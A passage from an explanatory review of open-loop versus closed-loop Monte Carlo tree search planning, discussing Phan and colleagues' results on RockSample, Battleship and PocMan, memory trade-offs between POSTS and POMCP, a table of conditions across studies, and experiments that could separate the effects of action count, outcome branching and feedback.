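But a competition compares whole programs. The winner may have had faster code or a better way of evaluating states, so its ranking doesn't show how much leaving out feedback helped. To measure that, researchers would need to run the same program with an open-loop tree and with a closed-loop one.

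### Hidden states

Phan and colleagues compared open-loop planners with POMCP, the closed-loop planner for hidden states, on three kinds of problem. In RockSample, a robot uses a noisy sensor to decide which rocks are worth collecting. In Battleship, the agent fires at a grid to find hidden ships. PocMan is a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only part of the maze and the ghosts often move at random.

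| Problem | Actions | Possible observations | Result without a memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample, two sizes | 16 or 20 | 3 | Best open-loop planners about equal to POMCP |
| Battleship | 100 | 2 | Open-loop tree with Thompson sampling slightly better |
| PocMan | 4 | 1,024 | POMCP clearly better |

Phan and colleagues suggest that open-loop planning is a good alternative when the problem has many actions and little randomness, and the planner has little memory or computing time. In RockSample and Battleship, the result of every move is certain once the true state is known. In PocMan, the ghosts can force the agent to change direction at any moment.

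Open-loop search clearly lost only in PocMan, the problem where it removed the most branches, although the sizes of the search trees would have suggested the opposite result. In PocMan, a closed-loop tree can have up to 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 branches at each step, compared with 4 in an open-loop tree. In Battleship, a closed-loop tree can have up to 200, compared with 100 in an open-loop tree. A large number of outcomes makes closed-loop search harder, but it can also mean that the agent has more to react to.

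Some of the open-loop planners' success came from Thompson sampling. POMCP used UCB1, so the fairest comparison is with the open-loop tree that also used UCB1. That planner did worse than POMCP on RockSample and PocMan, but it was the best of all the planners on Battleship when it had 1,024 simulations or fewer. Phan and colleagues did not test a closed-loop tree with Thompson sampling, which would have completed the comparison.

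Phan and colleagues also tuned the planners unequally. They tried three exploration settings for Thompson sampling but only one for UCB1. The main tests used a horizon of 100 steps, although on the smaller version of RockSample, POMCP did best with 10 steps and the Thompson-sampling planners with about 50.

When memory was limited to fewer than 1,000 nodes, the bandit stack POSTS did best on RockSample and Battleship. It never needed more than 100 nodes. On PocMan, POMCP did better than POSTS once the limit rose above 100 nodes.

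But the node counts exaggerate how much memory POSTS saves. POSTS stores three numbers for each action at each node, so its 100 nodes hold 30,000 numbers in Battleship. A POMCP node stores a visit count and a value, so 1,000 nodes hold about 2,000 numbers, plus the links between nodes and any stored states. A memory limit set in bytes rather than nodes might have given a different result on Battleship.

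### Conditions and results

The table brings together the conditions in these tests.

| Conditions | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visible board positions, trained evaluation, 1 or 10 seconds per move | Cohen-Solal and Cazenave | Closed-loop search better on average and never clearly worse |
| Continuous states and actions, divided into a grid for the closed-loop planner | Weinstein and Littman | Open-loop search better |
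| Continuous states, five representative outcomes per action | Buşoniu and Tamás | Closed-loop planner better than HOLOP overall, but a planner that ignored noise did as well or better |
| Many video games, 40 milliseconds per move | *Rolling Horizon Coevolutionary Planning* | An open-loop planner won the 2014 competition |
| Hidden state, 16 to 100 actions, certain results of moves | Phan and colleagues | Similar results, with open-loop search ahead when the number of nodes was limited |
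| Hidden state, 4 actions, randomly moving ghosts | Phan and colleagues | Closed-loop search clearly better |

None of these tests varied the number of actions, the outcome branching or the value of feedback while keeping the other two fixed. PocMan differs from Battleship in all three. The board games combine visible states, shared table entries and trained networks, so their results don't show which of these helped closed-loop search most.

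Small changes to PocMan could vary each of the three conditions separately. Giving the agent four identical copies of each move would raise the number of actions from 4 to 16 without changing the best policy. Adding a meaningless random number to every observation would increase outcome branching without changing the value of feedback. With those random numbers still making every observation different, making the ghosts more or less predictable would change the value of feedback but not the outcome branching.

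The effect of the number of cooperating agents also needs a separate test. The factory experiments had up to eight agents but no closed-loop planner, while the comparisons above involve one agent or two opponents. An experiment could test whether open-loop search becomes more useful as the team grows by running both kinds of search on the same factory with two, four and eight agents, factoring joint actions the same way in both.
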